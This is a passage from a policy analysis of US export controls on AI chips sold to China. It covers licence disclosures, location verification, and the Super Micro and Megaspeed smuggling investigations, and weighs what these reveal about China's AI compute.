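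### Will the rule produce data or push rentals out of sight?

BIS learns about a customer from an application even if it rejects the application. If the operators of most large clusters apply, the government will have its first systematic list of the Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad.

But the rule also gives operators reasons to stay below the threshold. It counts data centres together if they are linked, meaning they share resources and work as a single system. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which is an early sign of how operators may respond. Ten unlinked data centres with 750 H100s each could serve a Chinese company without a licence. Hiding all of the rented compute this way would be much harder, because at ChinaTalk's median estimate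 it would take about 1,350 separate sites.

Chinese companies would gain less by moving to another country than under earlier proposals, because the restriction on serving them applies worldwide. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and new licence requirements under the rule. Customers could instead move to data centres inside the United States, which the rule does not appear to cover. Tan predicted this response to any control that applied only to foreign data centres. It would give Chinese companies more access than the rule is meant to allow, but American intelligence agencies might be able to watch their activity more easily.

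Some operators may not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", but this is a serious threat only to operators that expect to buy more American chips. Others may worry that applying would amount to admitting that past rentals broke the law, given what the rule asserts about earlier deployments. Tan also thinks the cost of customer checks could push foreign operators towards Chinese chips, although China has few to export now.

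BIS may struggle to check the applications it does receive. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that enforcing the rules on physical exports already strains BIS's resources. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule, rather than the bureau itself.

A low number of applications by 17 February could mean that operators have dropped their Chinese customers, or that they have kept them and said nothing. To tell which, BIS would need another source, such as cloud companies' billing records or intelligence.

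## What do export licences tell the US government about Chinese buyers?

Sellers of Nvidia's H200 have had to name their Chinese customers to BIS since January 2026, while foreign data-centre operators have until February to tell BIS about theirs. The H200 sellers' licence applications are the best test yet of how much BIS learns from licensing.

### What an exporter must disclose

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now considers them case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes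 a second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while its newer B200 is over both.

To qualify, an exporter has to give BIS:

- the number of chips of the same model shipped to customers in the United States, with evidence that sales to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of that amount
- confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and that no such user will get remote access
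- a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and of the physical security around the chips
- a list of intended cloud customers who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is
- a certificate from an independent American laboratory that the chips perform as described

The rule's introduction defines the 50% cap by number of units, while its legal text defines it by total processing performance. The two are equivalent for a single chip model. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the deal. It can test a sample from each batch.

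If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on those chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

| Fact | Sale without a licence | Licensed H200 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The seller knows, but BIS receives no application | The exporter names the buyer |
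| Final user | The seller may know only a distributor | The exporter names the final recipient and rules out military users |
| Quantity | In the seller's books | In the application, subject to the cap |
| Location | A delivery address at most | The recipient's address and a description of its security |
| Remote users | Only the buyer knows | The exporter lists intended users with ties to China or the seven other places |
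| Resale | The buyer need not tell BIS | Resale in China needs another licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column is a statement by the exporter, who often has to rely on the buyer for the information. The laboratory certificate is independent evidence of what the chips are, but not of where they go. The only promise in the rule is of "additional transparency on the commodities being exported".

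Under the new policy, BIS reviews exports case by case only if they ship from the United States, and it still refuses shipments from anywhere else by default. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States, where customs officials record it, before going to China.

BIS says it will routinely confirm what exporters tell it, "using any methods it deems appropriate". But the rule sets no schedule for inspections and does not require buyers to report later where the chips are or who is using them. BIS can add such conditions to individual licences.

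### Millions of requests, few deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish data from them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that exporters applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and that BIS approved more than 879,000.

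The approvals, which ran from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These four companies account for 31% of the chips approved. Nvidia's accounts never included a breakdown like this during the years of open sales, so licences do provide facts that the old public records lacked.

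The 3.4 million figure is less useful as a measure of Chinese demand, even though it is close to IDC's count of all AI cards sold in China in 2025, about 4 million. Several applications may have covered the same order, and buyers who expect rationing tend to request more than they need. Much of the requested total was also unrealistic under the cap. If all the requests had been for H200s, American customers would have had to buy 6.8 million of them. By late 2025 Nvidia had shipped only about 4 million H100s and H200s combined outside China.

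All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. The listing did not rule out a licence, because the H200 rule defines military users differently. BIS's information on the chips' use is the exporter's assurance that the work is civilian, and the approvals suggest that officials accepted it.

Approvals also don't show how many chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries in the released records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, less than 5% of the number of chips BIS had approved. Because an H200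 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, those 40,000 chips also equal about 6% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute. Even if the paperwork on these chips is good, it covers only a very small part of China's AI compute.

### Why so few H200s arrived

The main obstacle was the Chinese government. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Beijing had let in some of the chips, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That fits Grunewald's figure, although he published five days later and may have drawn on the same reporting. An earlier report by The Information suggested that Beijing might eventually admit fewer than 200,000 for training models, and wanted companies to run finished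 models on Chinese chips.

Tang and Tran had already concluded in February that the H200 decision did not seem to be changing China's push to replace American chips.

If Kessler and Reuters' sources were both right, nearly all of the large Hong Kong stock arrived after the middle of July. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. The incentive to divert more is strong because, by the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. BIS should know which company it licensed each batch for, but if somebody else ends up with the chips, its record will be wrong about who has them.

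There is less evidence that buyers objected to the licence conditions. Exporters applied to sell 3.4 million chips, which they probably wouldn't have done if few Chinese companies were willing to be named in the applications. Triolo had expected the duty to reveal customers to be a problem, and it may well bother cloud companies, which have to name the people who rent from them.

Chinese buyers can avoid some of the paperwork by choosing less powerful chips that comply with the export limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the limits and have a combined list price above $35 billion. BIS presumably gets no list of remote users for these cards. The order may have had more to do with Beijing's limits on the H200 than with US licence conditions, but it still fell outside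 the licensing system that was supposed to show what three of China's largest AI companies buy.

### A licence for an empty office

At least one approved company was hard to find. The Commerce Department had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish republication of a New York Times investigation, describes the reporters' visit to the company's registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. The building was empty, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. Its directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of the company.

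New Matrix was about 17 months old and had almost no presence online. Its owner had links to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024, according to 彭's (2026) Taiwanese summary of the investigation, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but the US government has not confirmed this. The New York Times had raised questions about another approved company, Maginfra, in September. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the businesses had ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military.

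A young firm may register at one address and work at another, so an empty registered office does not prove that a company is fake. But New Matrix's job was to assemble servers for other companies, so if BIS knew little about New Matrix, it may also have known little about where the servers would go. An official who visited the address before approval would have had the same questions as the reporters, so either nobody from BIS visited or officials had an explanation that they have not published.

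Kessler's staff may also have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Foreign Affairs Committee said the released applications included requests by Nvidia to sell through possible smuggling fronts. The committee's chairman wants tighter controls, so its claim warrants some caution. Still, the applications gave officials those intermediaries' names, which sales without a licence requirement would not have done.

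### Inspecting chips in China

BIS can test an exporter's claims with an end-use check, a visit to the buyer either before approval or after delivery. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's Ministry of Commerce has to agree to each visit there, and its officials normally accompany the BIS officers.

BIS gained some leverage in October 2022. It announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would start putting the company it wanted to visit on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the stricter Entity List. The Chinese ministry became more cooperative soon afterwards, so in this case the tightening of 2022 improved access, at least for a while.

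But BIS still makes few visits relative to the trade they are supposed to cover. In the years before the chip controls, it made dozens a year in China, across every kind of controlled product.

H200s should be easier to inspect than most goods because a few companies hold them in large numbers. The 40,000 that Grunewald estimates would fill about 5,000 servers, and inspectors might see most of those by visiting a few sites. They could count the machines and compare serial numbers with Nvidia's shipping records to confirm that the chips had reached the declared buyer, which they can't confirm from a licence application.

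A site visit would show little about the following month, because the buyer knows the date in advance and can move servers afterwards. An inspector also can't tell from looking at a rack who is logged in remotely or what the machines are computing. To check the list of remote users, BIS would need the buyer's access logs, which the H200 rule does not require anyone to hand over.

### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

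Location verification might fill some of the gap between visits. The most promising version relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the reply. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the delay gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

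distance ≤ signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, round trip, it must be within 400 kilometres. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 50% faster, the limit would be 600 kilometres. The chip could be in Johor but not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. With several servers, a regulator can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

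A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, making the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore considers this method hard to fake, although it is much less precise than GPS. A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean either that the chip has moved or only that the network is congested.

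Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, so it might miss chips moved between those two cities, the most tempting route for the 600,000 H200s in storage.

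Location verification would also do little to confirm that a buyer is following the terms of an H200 licence. The licence allows the chip to be in China, and an error of 20 miles is too large to show whether a chip in Beijing is in the licensed buyer's data centre or in another company's across town. Even that accuracy would probably require servers inside China, which the Chinese government would have to permit.

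### Which chips can answer?

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that argues for mandatory checks. The H200 belongs to the same generation, so the method could probably work on it too. When Nvidia's own tracking software became public in late 2025, the company planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features for proving a chip's identity.

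That software, Fleet Intelligence, covered about 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026. That is less than 1.5% of the 7 million chips in Huang's shipment totals from a year earlier. Nvidia now plans to require location verification from smaller cloud companies outside the United States, the group that analysts of rented compute know least about. It has not said when the requirement will start.

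Cost doesn't seem to be the main barrier. IAPS estimated that a chipmaker could set up a software-only system and run it for several years for less than $1 million, roughly the price of one eight-chip H200 server in mainland China. Following up on chips that don't respond would cost extra.

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* compared ways to check on chips. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* His team assessed five kinds of check: visiting the chips, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, tracking them with inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal delay. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and signal delay met all four criteria.

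The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Visits would still be useful for following up suspicious results. Feldgoise also said that signal delay has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. One limitation is that a chip must be switched on and connected to respond. A smuggler can keep a stolen server offline, though this makes it look suspicious.

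Location checks would help BIS choose which exported chips to investigate first, even if they only raised suspicion. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea where to start. The checks would separate chips that are very likely where they should be from those that might not be.

Location checks might also make estimates of smuggling, such as Epoch AI's, less uncertain. If every new chip sold to Southeast Asia had to report its location, the share that stopped reporting would give researchers a rough upper limit on the share diverted from the region. Some of the missing chips would be broken or in storage, but investigators could check a sample to estimate how many.

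### The Chip Security Act

Exporters do not yet have to put security mechanisms on advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them before export, and they could include periodic location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The duty to report may matter as much as the technology, because exporters now have little reason to look for such evidence.

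Chipmakers oppose the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the House version, says the company responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he raised technical safeguards, though never in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, which got no response from Nvidia. The demonstration on H100s and Nvidia's own software make Foster's account more believable than the trade association's.

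Nvidia's commercial objection is stronger. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that foreign customers may trust Nvidia's products less if the US government can demand to know where the chips are. The Chinese government also opposes tracking. If a tracking requirement discouraged Chinese companies from buying licensed chips, BIS would have fewer chips to verify.

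In mid-November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. It had not become law by early December.

### What location checks can't reach

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that BIS would still have to verify separately who is using a chip and for what, however precise the location check is. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

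Neither American export licences nor location checks through American servers will show where many of the chips in China are. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips have no reason to install Nvidia's software on the hundreds of thousands they already have, and can block its connection if they do. BIS also has no practical way under American law to make Huawei or Cambricon build location checks into their chips.

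## What have investigations and audits uncovered?

Investigators can learn about chips that will never respond to a location check. They start with a seller's order records and trace the goods, payments and messages towards China. Under the disclosure argument, this is a main benefit of the controls, because officials had little reason to examine those records while the sales were legal. The two largest public cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, show roughly how much officials learn this way and how long it takes.

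### Super Micro's $2.5 billion customer

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the allegations in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. Many of the servers allegedly went from American factories to Super Micro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. Prosecutors say a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

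Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be a fifth of two years' purchases in about three weeks. They give no value for the servers diverted at other times. The scheme may have sped up, as they allege, or they may have the best evidence for those weeks.

They also give dollar values rather than chip counts. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips by assuming that half were B200s. At eight chips per server, that would be 10,000 servers, including about 2,000 in the $510 million batch. An FBI official mentioned only "hundreds of servers" when announcing the charges. So outsiders have to guess how much compute was involved, even in the best-documented case.

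The public learned about the spring 2025 shipments ten months after they happened and more than a year after the purchases began. BIS knew earlier and had put a hold on shipments to Company-1.

Grunewald cites reporting that the servers went to a Bangkok firm called OBON. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. Anyone who knew the size of the orders could have spotted this problem without a site visit. The defendants seem to have expected questions about capacity. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough space.

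All of this is alleged, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Super Micro is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states. Its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened their own investigation.

### Fake servers with real labels

The case also casts doubt on information from inspections. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of 2024 Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled its storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The real servers had already left for China. Prosecutors also allege that the Taiwan manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

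Some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. The broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. The Justice Department has not said whether the inspectors were fooled.

If the allegations are true, inspectors learn very little from counting boxes and reading labels. Serial numbers read electronically from the running chips would be much harder to fake. But this check would take longer, and a warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run the machines.

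### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is a harder case because part of its business was probably legal. It bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those rentals were generally legal at the time unless Megaspeed or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. It is unclear who controls Megaspeed. According to the news aggregator Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia said in late 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS later traced a network of owners who may have ties to China. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes Alibaba look almost like the owner.

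The other question is whether all the chips stayed in Southeast Asia. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official side of the timeline, and press reports supply most of the rest:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
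| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visit the company and interview its chief executive |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia audits Megaspeed at the US government's request and finds about 86,000 chips |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia says it has checked more warehouses |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg reports Nvidia's statement that it has identified "substantially" all of the chips |
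| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

The count of 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records for 2023 to November 2025. The count of 86,000 comes from Nvidia's visits to data centres. Chips can sit in storage, so the difference of 50,000 is not direct evidence of smuggling. In October 2025 Senator Cotton's office cited a report that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Some of the missing chips may also have only just arrived. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the 136,000 includes these chips, they could account for about a third of the gap.

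Those chips are also awkward for Nvidia because they arrived five months after it said it had stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacements. It seems unlikely that $787 million of new chips were parts or replacements, but a distributor might have sold them from stock it bought earlier.

Nvidia's own assurances are difficult to assess. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through partners, its count was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia checked the warehouses against a list with the same gap, it could have found every chip on the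 list and still missed 50,000. That would explain how Nvidia could consider its audit complete when Bloomberg did not, but nobody has confirmed it.

Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Super Micro allegations also raise the question of whether Nvidia's staff saw working machines or only boxes. Nvidia has a strong interest in finding that no chips are missing, because missing chips would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its products.

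### What is alleged and what is proved

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips, and the wording of its blacklisting does not contradict that. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not state that any diversion took place. The joint statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Investigations in Singapore and the United States were both still open in late November, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

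The most damaging evidence is a recent Bloomberg report, relayed in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026), on regulatory filings that link Megaspeed to a data-centre campus in China with smuggled Nvidia chips. A company controlled by Megaspeed's former majority owner reportedly owns at least some of the chips. This doesn't establish that Megaspeed imported them.

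Nvidia has changed its position on smuggling in general, though not on Megaspeed. On 1 December 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told House members under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that two days later he told senators he believed smuggling was happening. He added that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

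Huang's admission matters because he had long denied the problem, but it contains no number. He could not tell the House committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Among the larger allegations about smuggled chips, the plea deal over 1,776 H100s is still one of the few in which a defendant has accepted a quantity.

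### What investigators learn, and what they miss

Court cases are best at revealing past shipments, the intermediary companies and how the parties paid. The Super Micro indictment describes the route, the dates, the false paperwork and payments that passed through New York banks. The conspirators' encrypted messages covered how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from American officials, so prosecutors probably know delivery addresses they have not published. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages from another case that go back to March 2024, more than two years before the article appeared.

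A delivery address from May 2025 may no longer show where the chips are, since servers can be resold or moved. Even if Nvidia did count every one of Megaspeed's chips, they may have moved too, because Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant. Any machines in those buildings presumably had to go somewhere else.

The final user is often missing from public accounts too. The Justice Department's announcement in the Super Micro case names no Chinese customer. Some of the best evidence about users has come from Chinese records. Chinese tax invoices show that one firm, Sharetronic, bought about 300 servers with restricted chips and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Grunewald describes financing documents in which the AI developer Moonshot rents restricted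 servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Journalists found these companies, which investigators starting from American sellers might never have reached.

### Why one arrest can expose years of shipments

An arrest can expose earlier shipments because the smuggler's messages, bank records and orders cover those too. Epoch AI assumes this in its detection rate.

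Suppose, as an invented example, that each shipment has a 5% chance of leading investigators to the smuggler. Someone who sends one shipment a month for two years has a 71% chance of being caught at some point (1 − 0.95²⁴), and the evidence may then reveal all 24 shipments, or however many were sent by that date. In this way, officials could intercept very little and still learn about a large part of the trade.

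Prosecutions are a biased sample of smuggling. If 24 people each send one shipment, as many chips reach China as if one person sent all 24, but investigators would on average catch only about one of the 24 people. Large, long-running schemes will therefore be overrepresented among known cases. An analyst who looked only at indictments might conclude that a few big companies do nearly all the smuggling, even if many small dealers had escaped notice.

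American prosecutors also need a connection to the United States. The Super Micro case had several: an American manufacturer, servers assembled in the country, payments through New York and two suspects who could be arrested in California. A Malaysian reseller that sold Taiwanese-made servers to a Chinese buyer for yuan would have fewer of these connections, although American law might still forbid the sale. Even in the Super Micro case, one of the three defendants was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

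The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office.

Still, outsiders can check company statements against the charges. In a June 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited recent prosecutions to question whether Nvidia's public statements about diversion were accurate. Six months later, Nvidia's chief executive changed his account.

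### Permits and trackers

Some records exist only because of the controls. In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips that are exported from the country or pass through it. The Malaysian government can therefore learn from permit applications about shipments that its trade statistics leave out.

Smugglers are unlikely to apply for a permit, but the rule gives customs officers a reason to stop them. On 15 October 2026, officers intercepted a falsely declared $12.2 million shipment that had no permit. Its 30 servers were passing through the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport from one Asian country to another. The customs department linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one involving 72 servers seized in June, Fortune reported. One inspection thus led officers to connect several shipments, much as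 an arrest would. Officials would not say where the servers came from or where they were going, so the public learned about the smuggling method and the middlemen but not who the buyer was.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that American officials had also hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted. Some trackers were in the packaging and a few were inside the servers. A tracker can show where a server actually goes, which an invoice or customs form cannot, but only until its battery runs out or somebody finds it. Resellers told Reuters that they already check for trackers.

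Officials choose suspicious shipments to track, so the results can't be used to estimate how common diversion is. But if they tracked 500 randomly chosen shipments to Southeast Asia and 25 ended up in China, they could estimate that between about 3% and 7% of all such shipments were diverted. The estimate would be too low if smugglers removed some of the trackers. There is no public sign that officials have tried random sampling.

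### A small agency that depends on Nvidia

BIS has a small staff and budget for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026, which covers licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of controlled export. The 2025 budget was less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The agency had fewer than 600 employees at the time, and CNAS found that one export control officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australasia.

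BIS has so few officers abroad that it has to rely on companies to do some of the checking. In the Megaspeed case, BIS asked Nvidia for the sales records, and the government asked Nvidia to do the audit. Nvidia could identify its own chips better than anyone, but it was checking on its own customer, and its list of sales was incomplete. The company has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and Huang has promised to share information with the government.

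Information also flowed poorly from the government to Nvidia. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, the notice BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. It also says it asked the government whether it had to stop supplying Megaspeed and was told no. Nvidia did have some warning, since Huang testified that he had learned of the investigation in 2024. But Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since that year and did not blacklist it until November 2026. Chung's proposed intelligence team would be meant to close this kind of gap. The delay also suggests that the government may know about a company long before it takes any action the public can see.

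### Recovering information that the controls hid

Much of what investigators have found would have been easy to find without the controls. Chinese buyers could have ordered servers from Super Micro in their own names, without a pass-through company, false leases or replicas. Nvidia's regional accounts might still have missed these sales, because Super Micro is an American customer, and BIS would have received no licence applications. But Super Micro's order system would have contained the buyers' names and addresses, and the US government could have asked for them. Investigators needed a criminal case to recover part of that information, and the public got a summary of it at least ten months after the shipments.

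Some of the information in the case files would not have been available without the controls. Sellers in an open market also lost track of chips once distributors resold them, and would have had no reason to ask about the final user. Malaysia's transit permits and the evidence from BIS's visit to Megaspeed are both new. But without the controls, Alibaba could have bought the same chips for its data centres in China, and would have had less reason to finance a Singaporean company that kept them in Malaysia.

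The cases also cover only part of the compute missing from the sales records. Even if every allegation on Epoch AI's list were true and every chip had reached China, the total would be about 43% of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled compute, or about 26% without the disputed Megaspeed chips.

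## Have Chinese owners become more secretive, and what can be observed anyway?

If Chinese owners publish less, outsiders will have fewer leads like the tax invoices and loan documents that pointed to users of restricted chips.

Chinese owners have stopped contributing to at least one useful record, the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that China stopped submitting machines in 2022. The ranking dates from 1993 and uses results that owners choose to submit. An entry for a machine with AI chips usually gives its number of accelerator cores, and dividing that by the number of cores in each chip gives the number of chips.

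Pilz and his co-authors think Chinese owners probably became more secretive because of American sanctions. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the US government often sanctioned Chinese organisations after they announced new supercomputers. It put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on the Entity List because of concerns about military use. Pilz and his co-authors are inferring the owners' motive, but if they are right, the owners were reacting to sanctions that began before the October 2022 chip controls, so those controls probably explain little of the secrecy.

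The withdrawal also matters less for AI than for other kinds of computing. The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve equations in 64-bit arithmetic, while AI mostly uses arithmetic of 16 bits or fewer. Companies own most large AI machines, and few companies in any country want to interrupt a machine's normal work to run a benchmark.

### A test against IDC's totals

A more direct test is whether researchers now find a smaller share of China's AI machines. Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers worldwide from company announcements, Top500 entries and web searches. For each year, they divided the total 16-bit speed of the Chinese machines by IDC's estimate for all of China. In the table, speeds are in quintillions of operations per second. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares each year's increase in the dataset with the increase in IDC's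 total.

| End of year | Chinese machines in dataset | IDC's total for China | Coverage | Coverage of the year's increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% | n/a |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% | 10% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% | 34% |

Because coverage stayed between 10% and 20%, Pilz and colleagues concluded that any extra secrecy had little effect on their data. Coverage of the computing power added each year varied much more. In 2023, the first full year of the controls, the dataset captured only about 5% of what IDC estimated China had added, as one would expect if owners had started hiding new machines. But the share rose to 34% in 2024, after the US had tightened the controls. A single cluster can also change these shares a lot. The dataset's whole increase for 2023 equaled about 7,300 H100s, so finding one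 more cluster of that size would have doubled that year's share.

Even steady coverage would not rule out harm from secrecy. The dataset missed at least 80% of IDC's total in every year, and the missing part could have shifted from ordinary company servers to smuggled chips without changing the percentage covered.

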